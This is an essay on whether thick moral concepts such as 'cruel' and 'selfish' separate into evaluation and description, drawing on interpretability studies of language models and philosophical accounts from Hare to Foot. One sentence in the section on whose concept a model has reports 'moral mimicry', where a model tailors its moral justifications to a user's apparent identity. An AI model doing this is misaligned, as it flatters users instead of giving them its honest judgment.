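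The same study includes a test close to the shared-vector test for separability. The researchers averaged the difference between the acceptable and unacceptable versions of pairs from the four non-moral standards, then added the result to the models' hidden states about three quarters of the way through the layers. In all 14 models, this raised the evaluation of moral acts as well as of manners and hedges. A direction computed from moral pairs alone was similar, with cosines between 0.72 and 0.94.

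### What the heads might be doing

The ten heads contribute to more than judgments of conduct. Their share of the effect was about a fifth smaller for the 40 pairs about things, such as the taste of ripe strawberries, than for pairs about manners or prudence. To test whether this was because things have no conduct to judge, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person who has done nothing to be judged for, such as winning or losing the raffle at a village fair. Without the word "morally", the ten heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs that judge conduct by a non-moral standard (a ratio of 1.00). With the word, their share was about halfway between those for conduct and for things. These 58 pairs are less reliable than the others because language models checked them instead of the annotators.

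So the same heads may process both losing a raffle and cheating in one. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, *cruel* contains two evaluations, one of what the victim suffers and one of the act. If the same heads handle both, suppressing them to remove the verdict on a cruel act will probably also change how bad the model rates the suffering. The model might then stop calling the act cruel, and an experimenter could easily mistake this for evidence that the concept has no parts.

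The heads may also contribute more to choosing the answer words than to evaluation. In every test so far, the models chose between positive and negative words, such as "right" and "wrong", and a head that helps with that choice would be useful for any standard. To avoid such words, the researchers showed the models both versions of a pair as Option A and Option B and had them complete "I choose Option". The models picked the better version in a median of 90% of the pairs. Removing the ten heads still reduced the preference by 24% on moral pairs and 21% on the others. But this had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets of ten heads in only 6 of the 14 models for moral pairs and 7 for the others, and in two instruction-trained models the preference grew. In about half the models, then, the heads may mainly help to put a verdict into words.

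A shared set of heads would fit Hare's view, but it would also fit the views of most of his opponents. Hare would expect shared heads because he thinks *cruel* and *rude* add the same sort of condemnation to different descriptions. But the words that counted as answers were thin or nearly thin, such as "wrong" and "acceptable", and most of Hare's opponents also think that people can move from *cruel* to *bad*. Harcourt and Thomas hold that every cruel act is bad, as every red thing is coloured, and a network could use one mechanism to recognise colour without storing red as colour plus something else. Roberts could add that the evaluation in "mocking" is already there before the heads turn it into "wrong".

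The result fits less well with the view that cruelty and rudeness are bad in unrelated ways, which gives no reason to expect shared heads. It would be stronger evidence for separability if the same heads determined whether a model answered "cruel" or "kind", "rude" or "polite", and "gaudy" or "tasteful", but Liga and colleagues didn't use thick words as answers.

### Where the kind of standard is

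Liga and colleagues tested whether the models could identify which standard a phrase involved, even if they handle every standard with the same heads. After five example sentences that introduced the possible answers, the models had to complete phrases ending in "is a matter of" with a word for one of the five standards, such as "manners" for etiquette or "beauty" for aesthetics. They gave the highest probability to the standard the annotators had chosen for 81% to 92% of the phrases, compared with 20% for guessing. Their errors were often ones people might make, such as taking a matter of manners for one of taste.

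The eight models with up to 3 billion parameters carry information that separates moral pairs from others even when the prompt names no standard. The researchers gave them prompts that ended in "is" and applied the Jacobian lens, which treats the remaining layers as linear to estimate, at each layer, which words the model is on its way to producing. At the best layer, a randomly chosen moral pair scored higher for moral words than a randomly chosen pair from another standard 95% to 99% of the time.

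Moral phrases also differ in topic from etiquette phrases, so the models might have been tracking topic. The researchers tested this with 23 "twins", which describe almost the same conduct in nearly the same words but differ in who bears the consequences. In one example, someone drives off without fastening a child's seatbelt, and in its twin she drives off without fastening her own. Annotators would normally see the first as a moral matter and the second as a matter of prudence. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time.

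The model doesn't seem to represent the standard in one particular place, though. A classifier identified it from the output of the ten evaluation heads in 83% of cases, and did equally well with ten randomly chosen heads. The evaluation heads evidently pass this information along, but it doesn't change how much they contribute to the evaluation.

On the simplest version of separability, removing the information about the standard should not change the verdict. The researchers used the lens to find a direction for the moral words, then removed it from the hidden state of one layer or swapped it for the direction of another standard. In seven of the eight models, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2% to 11%, while the preference on other pairs fell by less or not at all. The researchers can't have produced this effect by choosing a direction that suited their examples,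 because the direction came from the words for the standards, not from the pairs.

An effect of a few per cent shows that the verdict depends to some extent on the standard, but the two could still be separate. A separabilist can say that a model first works out that an act is a moral matter and then uses this to decide how serious it is. The results for the twins fit this reading. In 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models judged harm to others more strongly than the same harm to oneself. No combination showed the reverse.

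Another result fits a clean split less well. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for the non-moral phrases from the average for the moral ones, which should give a direction that marks a phrase as a moral matter without judging it good or bad. Adding this direction made all 14 models more likely to call a phrase a matter of morality, but it also lowered their evaluation of everything, including the pairs about things. Perhaps people write about moral subjects mostly when somebody has done wrong, so networks learn to represent the subject with some of the disapproval. Subtracting averages to find the descriptive part of *cruel* would probably run into the same problem.

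### Why the "moral" features followed a word

Liga and colleagues also searched for moral features using 14 sparse autoencoders. In each one, they found between 37 and 222 features that reacted more strongly to the changed words in a moral pair than to those in a neutral pair. This part of their study is a reason for caution when searching for a feature for *cruel*, even though the features looked like a varied set of moral concepts.

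They then swapped the last words of the prompts they gave Llama-3.2-1B, so that the neutral prompts ended in "morally" and the moral ones in "typically". They measured the average activity of the 91 features they had found in one autoencoder.

| Prompt | Last word | Average activity |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Another norm | "morally" | 0.108 |
| Neutral | A neutral word such as "typically" | 0.001 |
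| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |

The features follow the last word much more than the subject, probably because of how they were found. The researchers read the hidden state at the last token, which was "morally" in one set of prompts and something else in the other. A feature that responds to the word "morally" is inactive on the neutral prompts, so it can't change between the two versions of a neutral pair. On the moral prompts it is active, and any small effect of the earlier words will make its activity vary. It therefore passes the test even if it has nothing to do with whether an act is right.

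The new pairs confirmed this in all 14 autoencoders. When the prompt ended in "morally", phrases about things, such as a harvest after steady rain, activated the features 70% to 99% as much as moral phrases did, depending on the autoencoder. Without the word, moral phrases activated the features only 1% to 33% as much as they did with it. The features responded to "ethically" about four fifths as strongly as to "morally", to "socially" about half as strongly and to "logically" about a third as strongly. "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence had almost no effect, because the researchers were then reading the model's state at the word "is".

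A search for *cruel* could go wrong in the same way. If a researcher compares prompts that end in "was cruel" with prompts that end in "was long", she will find features for the word "cruel", and they may be just as active for "The winter was cruel". She could avoid this by ending all her prompts with the same word and varying only the act.

Not finding a good moral feature in the autoencoders doesn't show that the models lack one. The autoencoders reconstructed each hidden state fairly well but captured very little of the difference between the two versions of a pair. When the prompt included "morally", the difference reconstructed by 13 of the 14 autoencoders was less accurate than assuming no difference.

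### Six moral directions with something in common

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson examines whether different parts of morality have something in common, as shared heads suggest different standards do. He trained a linear probe for each of the six moral foundations on OLMo models, a family from the research institute Ai2. Each probe had to distinguish 32 sentences about one foundation, such as loyalty or sanctity, from neutral sentences matched for length, structure and topic. A linear probe's weights form a direction, so he could measure the angles between the six directions.

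In the 1-billion-parameter model, the directions for care, fairness and the other concepts had an average pairwise cosine of 0.26. If all of this overlap comes from one common component of equal size in each direction, that component makes up about a quarter of each direction's squared length, and the rest is specific to the individual concept.

Comparison with neutral text can create overlap by itself, since all the probes might pick up whatever makes a sentence not neutral. As a control, Reblitz-Richardson built six more probes in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. They reached perfect accuracy, but the average cosine between their directions was only 0.013. With a poor design that compared all six properties with one shared set of neutral sentences, the average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral probes.

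The moral overlap is therefore real, but it may not reflect evaluation. The probes separate moral text from neutral text, not good conduct from bad, so they could overlap because they all detect something like whether a sentence raises a moral issue. They could also be detecting emotional force, because people write about betrayal with more feeling than about neutral subjects. Reblitz-Richardson names this as the main question his controls leave open. One control was a sentiment probe, but a single emotional property can't show whether several would overlap. A fair control would use six emotional subjects that raise no moral issue, such as illness, homesickness and stage fright, each with its own matched neutral sentences.

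In the study's interventions, removing the direction for one moral foundation mainly disturbed how a larger model continued texts about that foundation. Reblitz-Richardson calls these checks preliminary because he didn't compare them with removing random directions. The results fit a model that represents moral relevance in general and then several kinds of it. On their own, they are weak evidence about how the model represents *cruel*, which differs from *kind* in more than its subject. The direction for care and harm captures whatever distinguishes talk of hurting and helping from neutral talk, and Reblitz-Richardson's method doesn't separate hurting from helping.

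### When moral value leaks into grammar and price

People can recognize that a confession of murder is well written. If a network stores an evaluation separately from the kind of standard behind it, it also has to track which evaluation belongs to which standard. Otherwise, a bad deed might make a sentence seem badly written. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested for this mistake.

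The researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, each in four versions with increasingly many grammatical errors, for a total of 68. The most ungrammatical version of the kidney sentence is "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." For a second set of 68, they left the grammar alone and added an irrelevant object to each scene at four price levels. For example, the kidney donor notices a watch on the nurse's wrist, which may be a $25 Casio or a luxury watch that costs thousands. By design, neither the number of errors nor the price is related to how good the deed is.

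Two groups of 67 English speakers rated the first set, one for morality and the other for grammar. The ratings were practically uncorrelated (r = .05), so people didn't mark down the grammar of sentences about wicked deeds. When Qwen2.5 7B rated the same sentences, its grammar and morality ratings correlated at .46, and GPT-3.5's correlated at .58. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to an ungrammatical sentence about paying for clean water out of "my retirement saving".

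The price ratings were more distorted. Qwen rated the objects fairly accurately on their own (r = .78 with the real prices). When the objects appeared in the scenes, its price ratings correlated at .73 with its moral ratings, so it rated a wall clock as worth less when the clock hung beside someone selling fake cancer drugs. Other models did worse, but the effect was very small in the strongest models Cho and colleagues tested.

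| Model | Grammar ratings and people's moral ratings | Price ratings and the model's own moral ratings | Price ratings and real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | .45 | .73 | .30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .41 | .89 | .03 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | .39 | .89 | .15 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | .09 | .46 | .61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .09 | −.01 | .96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .06 | .00 | .94 |

The comparison with people is better supported for grammar than for price, because nobody collected human price ratings for the scenes. People, too, might undervalue a clock in a swindler's shop. The prompt also asked the models to rate "the sentence" by the value of the object in it, which a weak model could easily misread as a request to judge the sentence itself.

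A model might also give sentences about terrible deeds low marks for grammar because such sentences are unusual and it finds their wording improbable. Cho and colleagues recalculated the correlation while holding constant perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is for a model. They print the result as .0491, which is probably a misprint for .491. If it is, improbable wording doesn't explain the correlation, but if the printed figure is right, improbable wording explains nearly all of it.

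Their interventions are better evidence that moral content is responsible. They computed a morality direction in Qwen from 48 pairs of sentences about extremely good and extremely bad deeds. On a separate set of scenarios, ablating this direction lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from .92 to .68 in the middle layers. At the same layers, the grammar ratings came closer to people's, and the correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from .20 to as high as .55. Ratings of animals' sizes served as a control, so the improvement isn't a general effect of disturbing the model.

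The best results came from a double dose. Ordinary ablation subtracts a hidden state's component along a direction v once. Cho and colleagues also subtracted it twice:

h′ = h − 2(h · v)v

Double ablation reverses the component along v, so a good deed now looks like a bad one in that direction. Single ablation also helped, but double ablation had more consistent and more selective effects. This is odd if v carries all of the moral information, because reversing the component should then reverse the leak and make bad deeds seem grammatical.

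Reversing v would correct the ratings better than removing it if v carries only part of the morality that leaks into them. Suppose a grammar rating is g + 0.2m + 0.2m, where g is the quality of the grammar, m is the goodness of the deed, and only the first 0.2m depends on v. Removing v leaves g + 0.2m, while reversing it gives g − 0.2m + 0.2m, which equals g. On this explanation, the leaked morality doesn't lie along one direction, and reversing v works by adding an opposite error of about the right size. Khan and colleagues similarly found that Qwen models still judged sentiment accurately without their emotion directions.

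The leak runs in only one direction, since bad grammar and cheap watches had almost no effect on the models' moral ratings, which correlated at .97 with people's in Qwen. If the models had one quantity for all goodness, clumsy grammar should make a kidney donation seem slightly worse. The missing effect is weak evidence on its own, because morality could contribute much more to that quantity than grammar does, and even a dozen mistakes are trivial beside an attack on a crowd. The projections onto the price direction also count against a single scale of goodness, which wouldn't change sign between layers. Better deeds had higher projections in Qwen's early layers but lower ones in its middle layers (r = −.80 at one layer).

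Training on human preferences may partly explain the correlations between the directions, because people who mark an answer as better don't record in what way it is better. It can't be the whole cause, since the correlations also appear in versions of the models without that training. Cho and colleagues suspect that ordinary language also contributes, since writers use "good" for deeds, meals and sentences.

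Leakage is roughly what one would expect if a model used one evaluation mechanism for everything and kept poor track of which standard it was applying. Both studies include Qwen2.5-7B, whose evaluation heads serve all five standards and whose ratings show severe leakage. Nobody has tested whether those heads cause the leakage, but a straightforward experiment would be to remove them while the model rates grammar and price.

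The price result is also the closest that these three studies come to the dispute about *cruel*, because a price is a matter of fact and, in the weaker models, a moral evaluation changes the estimate. This doesn't support the inseparabilist, because a model that lowers its estimate for a clock because its owner is a crook has made a mistake, which the better models in the table avoid. Someone can correctly decline to call a dentist cruel because there is nothing bad about what the dentist is doing. On McDowell's view, letting the evaluation guide how the word is applied is part of knowing what it means, so a model shouldn't lose the habit as it improves. A model that keeps morality out of its price estimates might still rely on it to decide which acts are cruel.

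## What do these experiments show about the concept itself?

Suppose researchers delete a shared evaluative direction from a language model, and the model still calls the right acts cruel but no longer expresses disapproval of them. Hare would probably take this as support for his view. An inseparabilist could answer that the result is about the numbers inside a computer, while the dispute is about the concept *cruel*. She can defend that answer in several ways, and separabilists can use some of the same points to discount results that seem to count against them.

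### Splitting a vector is easy

Take any hidden state h and any direction v of length one. Then

h = (h · v)v + [h − (h · v)v]

Any vector can be split into a part along a chosen direction v and a part at right angles to it. A researcher could therefore pick v at random, call the first part of the vector for "cruel" its evaluation and the second its description, and the two would still add up exactly to the original vector. The split is meaningful only if the network represents evaluation and description separately, so that a researcher can remove one and leave the other intact.

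This problem can arise in practice, as it did in the method that Webson and colleagues used on political terms. They had labels for connotation, such as the party of the member of Congress who was speaking. For two versions of their network they had no labels for denotation, so they counted whatever the connotation labels didn't explain as denotation, which they acknowledge feels backward. The outcome also depended on the classifier they used to remove the unwanted information. When it had one layer, a four-layer classifier could still recover that information as well as if they had removed nothing. Since a separate network did the splitting, the result doesn't show that any language model uses the two parts.

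Sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to choose a direction, but the features they produce depend partly on the training run. *From Found to Designed* (2026) cites large comparisons in which only a fraction of the features consistently reappeared when researchers retrained the autoencoder.

Separabilists can reply that they are making a prediction about how the model works, and arithmetic can't guarantee that the prediction is true. If the model's concept of cruelty has separate evaluative and descriptive parts, changing the evaluative part should affect the verdict, and changing the descriptive part should affect which acts the model calls cruel.

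Suppose someone proposes that a model judges selfishness in two steps, first checking whether an act fits a description and then condemning it if it does. To test this, researchers need a map that identifies which part of the hidden state holds the result of the first step. They copy that part from a run on one story into a run on another and check whether the answer changes as the proposal predicts. If the predictions hold for all such swaps, the proposed algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network. Even this standard is easy to meet if researchers may define the parts however they like.

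Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network fits every algorithm that gives the same answers if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They also built such maps for untrained language models with random weights, and the maps predicted the results of the swaps with 100% accuracy on a task about identifying a sentence's indirect object. With maps this flexible, one network could fit Hare's account and Burton's equally well.

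The problem doesn't arise if the maps have to be linear, as they are in most studies of language models. But Sutter and colleagues point out that there is no prior reason to think networks store everything linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a better reason for distrusting contrived maps. They accept that such a map gives researchers control over behaviour they have already examined, but argue that a good explanation should also predict new cases. In their example, a child has to say whether two pairs of pictures are alike, meaning that both pairs contain matching pictures or neither does. If she learned a general method from shapes and faces, she should also succeed with arrows.

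Researchers who locate a concept's evaluative part using stories about sharing food should test it unchanged on stories about sharing time or credit, because a contrived map would probably fail that test.

### Information that a model doesn't use

A direction can also carry information about a concept without affecting the model's behaviour, just as smoke carries information about fire but blowing the smoke away doesn't put the fire out. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat carrying information and causing behaviour as separate conditions on representation. One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes of its internal states identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. That accuracy is evidence only that the states carry information. For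 evidence that internal states cause behaviour, Goldstein and Levinstein turn to studies showing that a model's outputs depend on them.

A probe's accuracy may not reflect anything the model has learned. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can do well by memorising which words go with which label. To check for this, researchers give words random labels and see whether a probe can learn those too.

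Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a probe uses to detect truth with those the model uses to answer. The probe classifies factual statements as true or false from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features by how much the probe relied on them, and again by how sensitive the model's own answer was to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. Removing features that were on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed, against 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other (12.2% against 8.5%).

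Moral probes have the same weakness. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) trained probes on the five parts of the ETHICS benchmark, which cover justice, virtue, duties, consequences and common sense. When the scenarios were reworded without changing their meaning, the probes' predictions agreed poorly with the originals. Steering along the probe directions changed whether a model favored option A or option B, but it didn't make the model's ethical judgments more accurate. Xu and colleagues conclude that the probes rely partly on how the benchmark phrases its scenarios.

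A well-chosen control can show whether a result depends on a particular cue. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, wrote pairs of harmful and safe statements that differ only in the word "not", then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The replacement worsened the separation in models that had consistently separated harmful from safe statements, as it should if they were responding to the negation, but not in models without a consistent separation.

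Interventions answer this objection for whichever direction a researcher tests, and probes are still a sensible way to find candidates. The overlap Tiwari and colleagues found was small but about twenty times what chance would give. Interventions need careful scoring, though. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 shared features and tested 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The model had become more likely to say "False" without becoming more accurate. Similarly, a model that says "cruel" less often after an ablation may be just as good as before at telling cruel acts from others.

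### Parts of a vehicle and parts of a content

Philosophers of mind call the state that carries a content its vehicle. The parts of a vehicle needn't match the parts of its content. For example, "bachelor" is a single word, but its content seems to have parts, since a bachelor is an unmarried man. "Hot dog" is two words, but its content isn't a combination of *hot* and *dog*.

The structure of a vector need not match the structure of the concept it represents. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that probes could recover the subject, verb and object of a simple sentence from the hidden state of the full stop at its end, so a single vector carried content with at least three parts. A network could also spread a concept without parts over several directions, none of which means anything alone. So neither success nor failure in splitting the vector for "cruel"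 into evaluative and descriptive parts would settle the dispute between separabilists and inseparabilists.

The best reply is that a vehicle's parts have contents of their own if they play the right roles. Replacing "brown" with "black" in "brown dog" changes only the colour described, and it does the same in "brown shoe". Replacing "hot" with "cold" in "hot dog" doesn't produce a phrase for a cold sausage, because "hot" doesn't have its usual meaning there. An intervention that changes only the evaluation, across many different concepts, would be evidence that the part it changes is more like "brown" than like "hot".

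Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for a state to represent a property in a task. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. A state that represents the badness in *cruel* would have to be active when an act is bad and affect what the model says about the act. It would also have to be able to misrepresent badness, for example by being active for a dentist's drilling and leading the model to call the dentist cruel.

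The condition about error is the hardest to apply. If the state is active for the dentist, one researcher may say that the network mistook her act for a bad one, and another that the state never meant *bad*, only something like *painful and deliberate*. The second reading fits the network's behaviour perfectly, but any mistake can be given a reading that fits perfectly if the reading is complicated enough. Geiger and colleagues think we can speak of error only if we sometimes prefer a simpler account that fits slightly worse. Researchers can defend that preference, but they need more than the recordings to do so.

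A network may represent *bad* whenever it represents *cruel* without badness being part of the concept of cruelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Dancy's example that being a horse entails not being a wombat, although nobody thinks wombats are part of the meaning of "horse". So a direction for badness that is active whenever a model reads "cruel" is compatible with most accounts of thick concepts. It is more informative to test what the model can no longer do when that direction is removed.

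### Whose concept is it?

A language model learns about cruelty from text, without ever having been hurt. According to *The Grounding Gap* (2026), models anchor the meaning of abstract concepts differently from humans. One might conclude that the structure researchers find in a network is not the structure of our concept.

Goldstein and Levinstein reject the argument that a system trained only on text can't represent the world. But a model could represent cruelty and still have a different concept of it from ours. Its evaluations may also be less settled than a person's. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites work on "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its moral justifications to the user's apparent identity. Researchers who remove the condemnation from such a model need to know whose moral view it reflected.

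Grindrod (2026) offers a more modest defence in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*. A theory of meaning can draw on evidence from systems it isn't about, and a language model can be useful in the way scientific models are. The economist Thomas Schelling's model showed how householders' preferences could produce housing segregation, though it wasn't meant to explain any particular city. A network that applies "cruel" as people do, using a description and a separate verdict, would similarly show how a speaker could have such a concept, but not that human speakers do.

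The inference from a model to human speakers is stronger the more closely the model's use of the word matches theirs. Before looking inside a model, researchers could give it the sentences from the Zurich experiments and check whether it rates them about as contradictory as people do. They could also use models trained on roughly as much language as a child hears, which Grindrod expects to narrow the gap between models and human speakers.

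### Failures that refute nothing

Separabilists claim only that the evaluative and descriptive parts of a thick concept are separable in principle. An egg's yolk and white are distinct parts, even though nobody can separate them after scrambling. Training might mix the two parts of *cruel* just as thoroughly, and a failed ablation would then be evidence about training rather than about the concept.

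Successfully separating evaluation from description is more informative than failing to, because inseparabilists say it can't be done. In the philosophy of language, Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore argued that communication would be impossible if the interpretation of every sentence could vary with context. Grindrod thinks that an artificial system that worked this way and still acquired some of the abilities needed for communication would begin to count against their argument. Similarly, a network that lost the evaluation and still picked out the same acts would be an apparent counterexample to inseparability.

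Repeated failures can still be some evidence that a concept can't be split. Researchers could run the same procedure on terms that almost everyone agrees can be split, such as "death tax" for the estate tax. If the procedure worked on these in many models and languages but never on *cruel*, scrambling would be a less convincing explanation for the failures.

An inseparabilist can also say that a network that separates evaluation from description never had our concept, and a separabilist can say that a network that fails to separate them shows nothing about what is possible in principle. The results would be stronger evidence if both sides agreed beforehand which models count as having the concept and how many failures would matter.

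### How directly has anyone tested thick concepts?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have probed, steered or ablated matched thick terms in a language model to test whether the evaluation can be separated from the description. Liga and colleagues come closest in method. Their pairs vary what somebody does and which standard applies, and their interventions show what the model uses, but the answers they scored were thin words or the letters A and B. Kozlowski and colleagues included a scale from *kind* to *cruel*, but they changed the vectors of words such as "winter" and asked about associations.

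Xu and colleagues' probe for virtue may be the closest to a probe for thick words. Its task, from the virtue part of ETHICS, is to judge whether a trait such as "polite" or "rude" fits a character in a short scenario, so the answer depends on where a thick word applies. The probe was 95% accurate in Llama-3.3-70B. But whether a trait fits depends on both evaluation and description, and Xu and colleagues didn't try to separate the two. Their results on rewording also make the 95% hard to interpret.

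### An experiment on selfish

*Selfish* is a good word for a direct test, because researchers can easily vary how much somebody keeps for herself. In one story, Mara has ten sacks of grain after a bad harvest and keeps one, three, five, seven or nine of them while her neighbours go short. In half the versions, the village praises people who guard their own stores, and in the other half it condemns them. The amount she keeps is then unrelated to the village's evaluation, so a direction can't track one merely by tracking the other. Each version is written both with and without a good reason for keeping the grain, such as a sick child who can eat nothing else. Twenty stories varied this way would make 400 texts.

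Each text would come in three wordings. In the first, the narrator calls Mara selfish. In the second, the narrator reports that a cousin called her "selfish". The third contains no thick word. A direction that is equally active in the first two wordings probably tracks the word itself, like the features that followed "morally". A direction that tracks the narrator's own verdict should be active mainly in the first.

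The rest of the text has to be free of evaluation, so "kept nine sacks" is acceptable but "hoarded nine sacks" is not. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses less obvious cases, such as "obesity", which seems purely descriptive but carries judgments about discipline and responsibility.

To avoid building the answer into the test, the researchers should find the evaluative direction using other material. They could write pairs in which a narrator describes the same act, such as singing at dinner, and adds either that the singer was quite right or that he should have known better. The average difference between the two sets, a, would be a direction for approval of conduct. To exclude mere pleasantness, they could compute a valence direction u of length one from pairs about good and bad luck and take it out:

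v = a − (a · u)u

They would then scale v to length one. The evaluation heads that Liga and colleagues found process both luck and conduct, so this step might delete something the model needs to judge conduct. The researchers should therefore also run the experiment with a.

The researchers would ablate the direction while the model reads the texts that contain no thick word, and then measure two things. The first is whether the model still applies "selfish" to the cases that people call selfish when they read the same texts. Ablation can make a model reluctant to use a word at all, so the researchers should check how often a selfish case still scores higher than one that isn't selfish. They should also swap the order of the answers, given what Xu and colleagues found about options A and B.

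The other measure is whether the model still condemns Mara. The researchers could ask whether she did wrong, and also whether the village should put her in charge of the shared store. The second question matters because steering may only make the model less forthcoming. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), steering reduced one answer to a choice with no reasons, and another steered answer, about violence, began with the disclaimer that an AI has no personal beliefs. If the model's answers stop calling Mara's act wrong but still oppose putting her in charge of the store, the model hasn't lost its evaluation of her.

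The accounts predict different results if the model's internal states mirror the structure of the concept and the direction contains the thin evaluation and little else.

| Account | Does the model still apply *selfish* to the right cases? | Does it still condemn Mara? |
|---|---|---|
| Hare, Väyrynen | Yes | No |
| Blackburn | Mostly, but also to people whom speakers would excuse | No |
| Burton, Elstein and Hurka | Only roughly, since it can't tell greed from keeping grain for a good reason | No |
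| Kyle, Harcourt and Thomas | No | No |
| Williams, Dancy, Kirchin, Roberts | Yes | It may stop saying "wrong", but it still counts her selfishness against her |

The stories in which Mara has a good reason test Hare's view against Burton's. Hare could add the sick child to his description as an exception, but he would need an exception for every other good reason too, so the stories should include reasons that are hard to foresee. The question about the shared store tests Hare's view against Dancy's, much as a choice between brutal and gentler means would. If the model still prefers someone less selfish for the job after the ablation, Hare could object that the ablation was incomplete. The researchers would therefore need to show that the same ablation changes the model's choices when a story describes somebody only as "bad" or "good".

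### What the accounts predict for chaste

The researchers could also test words that some speakers find objectionable, such as "chaste". They could write stories about people who show more or less sexual restraint, in communities that admire restraint or see nothing admirable in it, and ask the model to answer as a member of each community. Hare would expect a member of the second community to still call restrained people chaste, but without praising them. If goodness is part of the word's meaning, as in Burton's type of analysis, this member should say that nobody is chaste. On Eklund's suggestion, restrained people are still chaste, although the word commits its users to a false claim. Väyrynen would expect this member to avoid the word, even in questions and denials.

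These answers would mainly show what the model has learned about how people talk, including people who object to the word. The researchers might learn more by measuring how active the approval direction is at the end of "Isolde is chaste", "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?". Väyrynen thinks that speakers take the approval for granted, so he should expect to find approval of restraint in all three. Kyle thinks that the denial suggests Isolde is unchaste, so he should expect disapproval of her in the second sentence. A single direction might mix approval of Isolde with approval of restraint, so the researchers would need to find separate directions for the two before they could test Kyle's prediction against Väyrynen's.

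Ablation bears on what happens to someone who gives up the values behind a word. Williams thought that people who step back from their practices may lose their traditional concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says they may instead keep the concept and either find a new evaluative point for it or stop using it. If they can do this, the old evaluation wasn't essential to the concept. A model that lost its approval of restraint but still sorted people into chaste and unchaste as before would be an example of keeping the concept, unless it had only learned to imitate how admirers of chastity use the word.

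## What would each result mean for moral naturalism?

If a model still sorted acts into cruel and not cruel after losing its disapproval of the cruel ones, one might conclude that cruelty is an ordinary fact about those acts, as open to study as how long they lasted. Moral naturalists already think something like this. They hold that there are moral facts and that these are natural facts, which can be studied empirically. But they disagree about how moral words connect with those facts, so the same result can support one naturalist's view and count against another's.

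### Three kinds of naturalism

Analytic naturalists think the meanings of moral words settle which natural properties the words stand for. The best-known version is in Frank Jackson's *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), which starts from the opinions about morality that ordinary people share. Some connect moral words with plain descriptions, such as the opinion that killing is usually wrong. Others connect moral words with one another, or with behaviour, such as the opinion that people tend to avoid acts they judge wrong. Jackson imagines people correcting these opinions until further reflection would change nothing, and he calls the result mature folk morality.

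He then replaces every moral word in this theory with a variable. If M(x₁, …, xₙ) is the result, and x₁ replaced "wrong", then

an act is wrong ⇔ there are properties x₁, …, xₙ such that M(x₁, …, xₙ) and the act has x₁

M contains no moral words, so the formula defines "wrong" without using any. One could define "goalkeeper", "defender" and "referee" together in this way, from what each may do to the others and to the ball. Thick words are a borderline case for Jackson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identifies descriptive words by a big list of those on the "is" side of "is" and "ought", and allows that it may be vague whether "honest" belongs there. It can stay in M if it does, but otherwise Jackson has to replace it with a variable too.

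Synthetic naturalists hold that goodness may be a natural property even if no definition of "good" mentions that property, just as water is H₂O although nobody could have found this out by thinking about the word "water". Richard Boyd holds that a moral word refers to the natural property that causally regulates its use, as H₂O regulated the use of "water" long before there were chemists. David Brink thinks that moral facts are made up of natural facts without being identical to them, roughly as a table is made up of particles. Nicholas Sturgeon argues that a property can be natural even if only moral words pick it out. Brink and Sturgeon are therefore non-reductive naturalists. Reductive naturalists, such as Peter Railton, expect that we could also pick out moral properties in non-moral terms.

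Philippa Foot defends the neo-Aristotelian kind of naturalism in *Natural Goodness* (2001), where she argues that people evaluate living things by what members of their kind need. An oak with feeble roots is defective, and so is a wolf that eats from the kill without joining the hunt. Human beings need to be able to rely on one another, so a person who is cruel or breaks her promises is defective in a comparable way. On this view, describing a creature as a member of its kind already involves judging how well it is doing, so nobody has to add an evaluation to the facts about human life.

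Naturalists have three main rivals. Non-cognitivists, such as Hare and Blackburn, deny that moral judgments serve mainly to state facts. Error theorists, such as Mackie, agree with naturalists that moral judgments are meant to state facts, but think there are no moral facts. Non-naturalists, such as Moore, believe in moral facts but think they are not natural ones.

### From offence to rudeness

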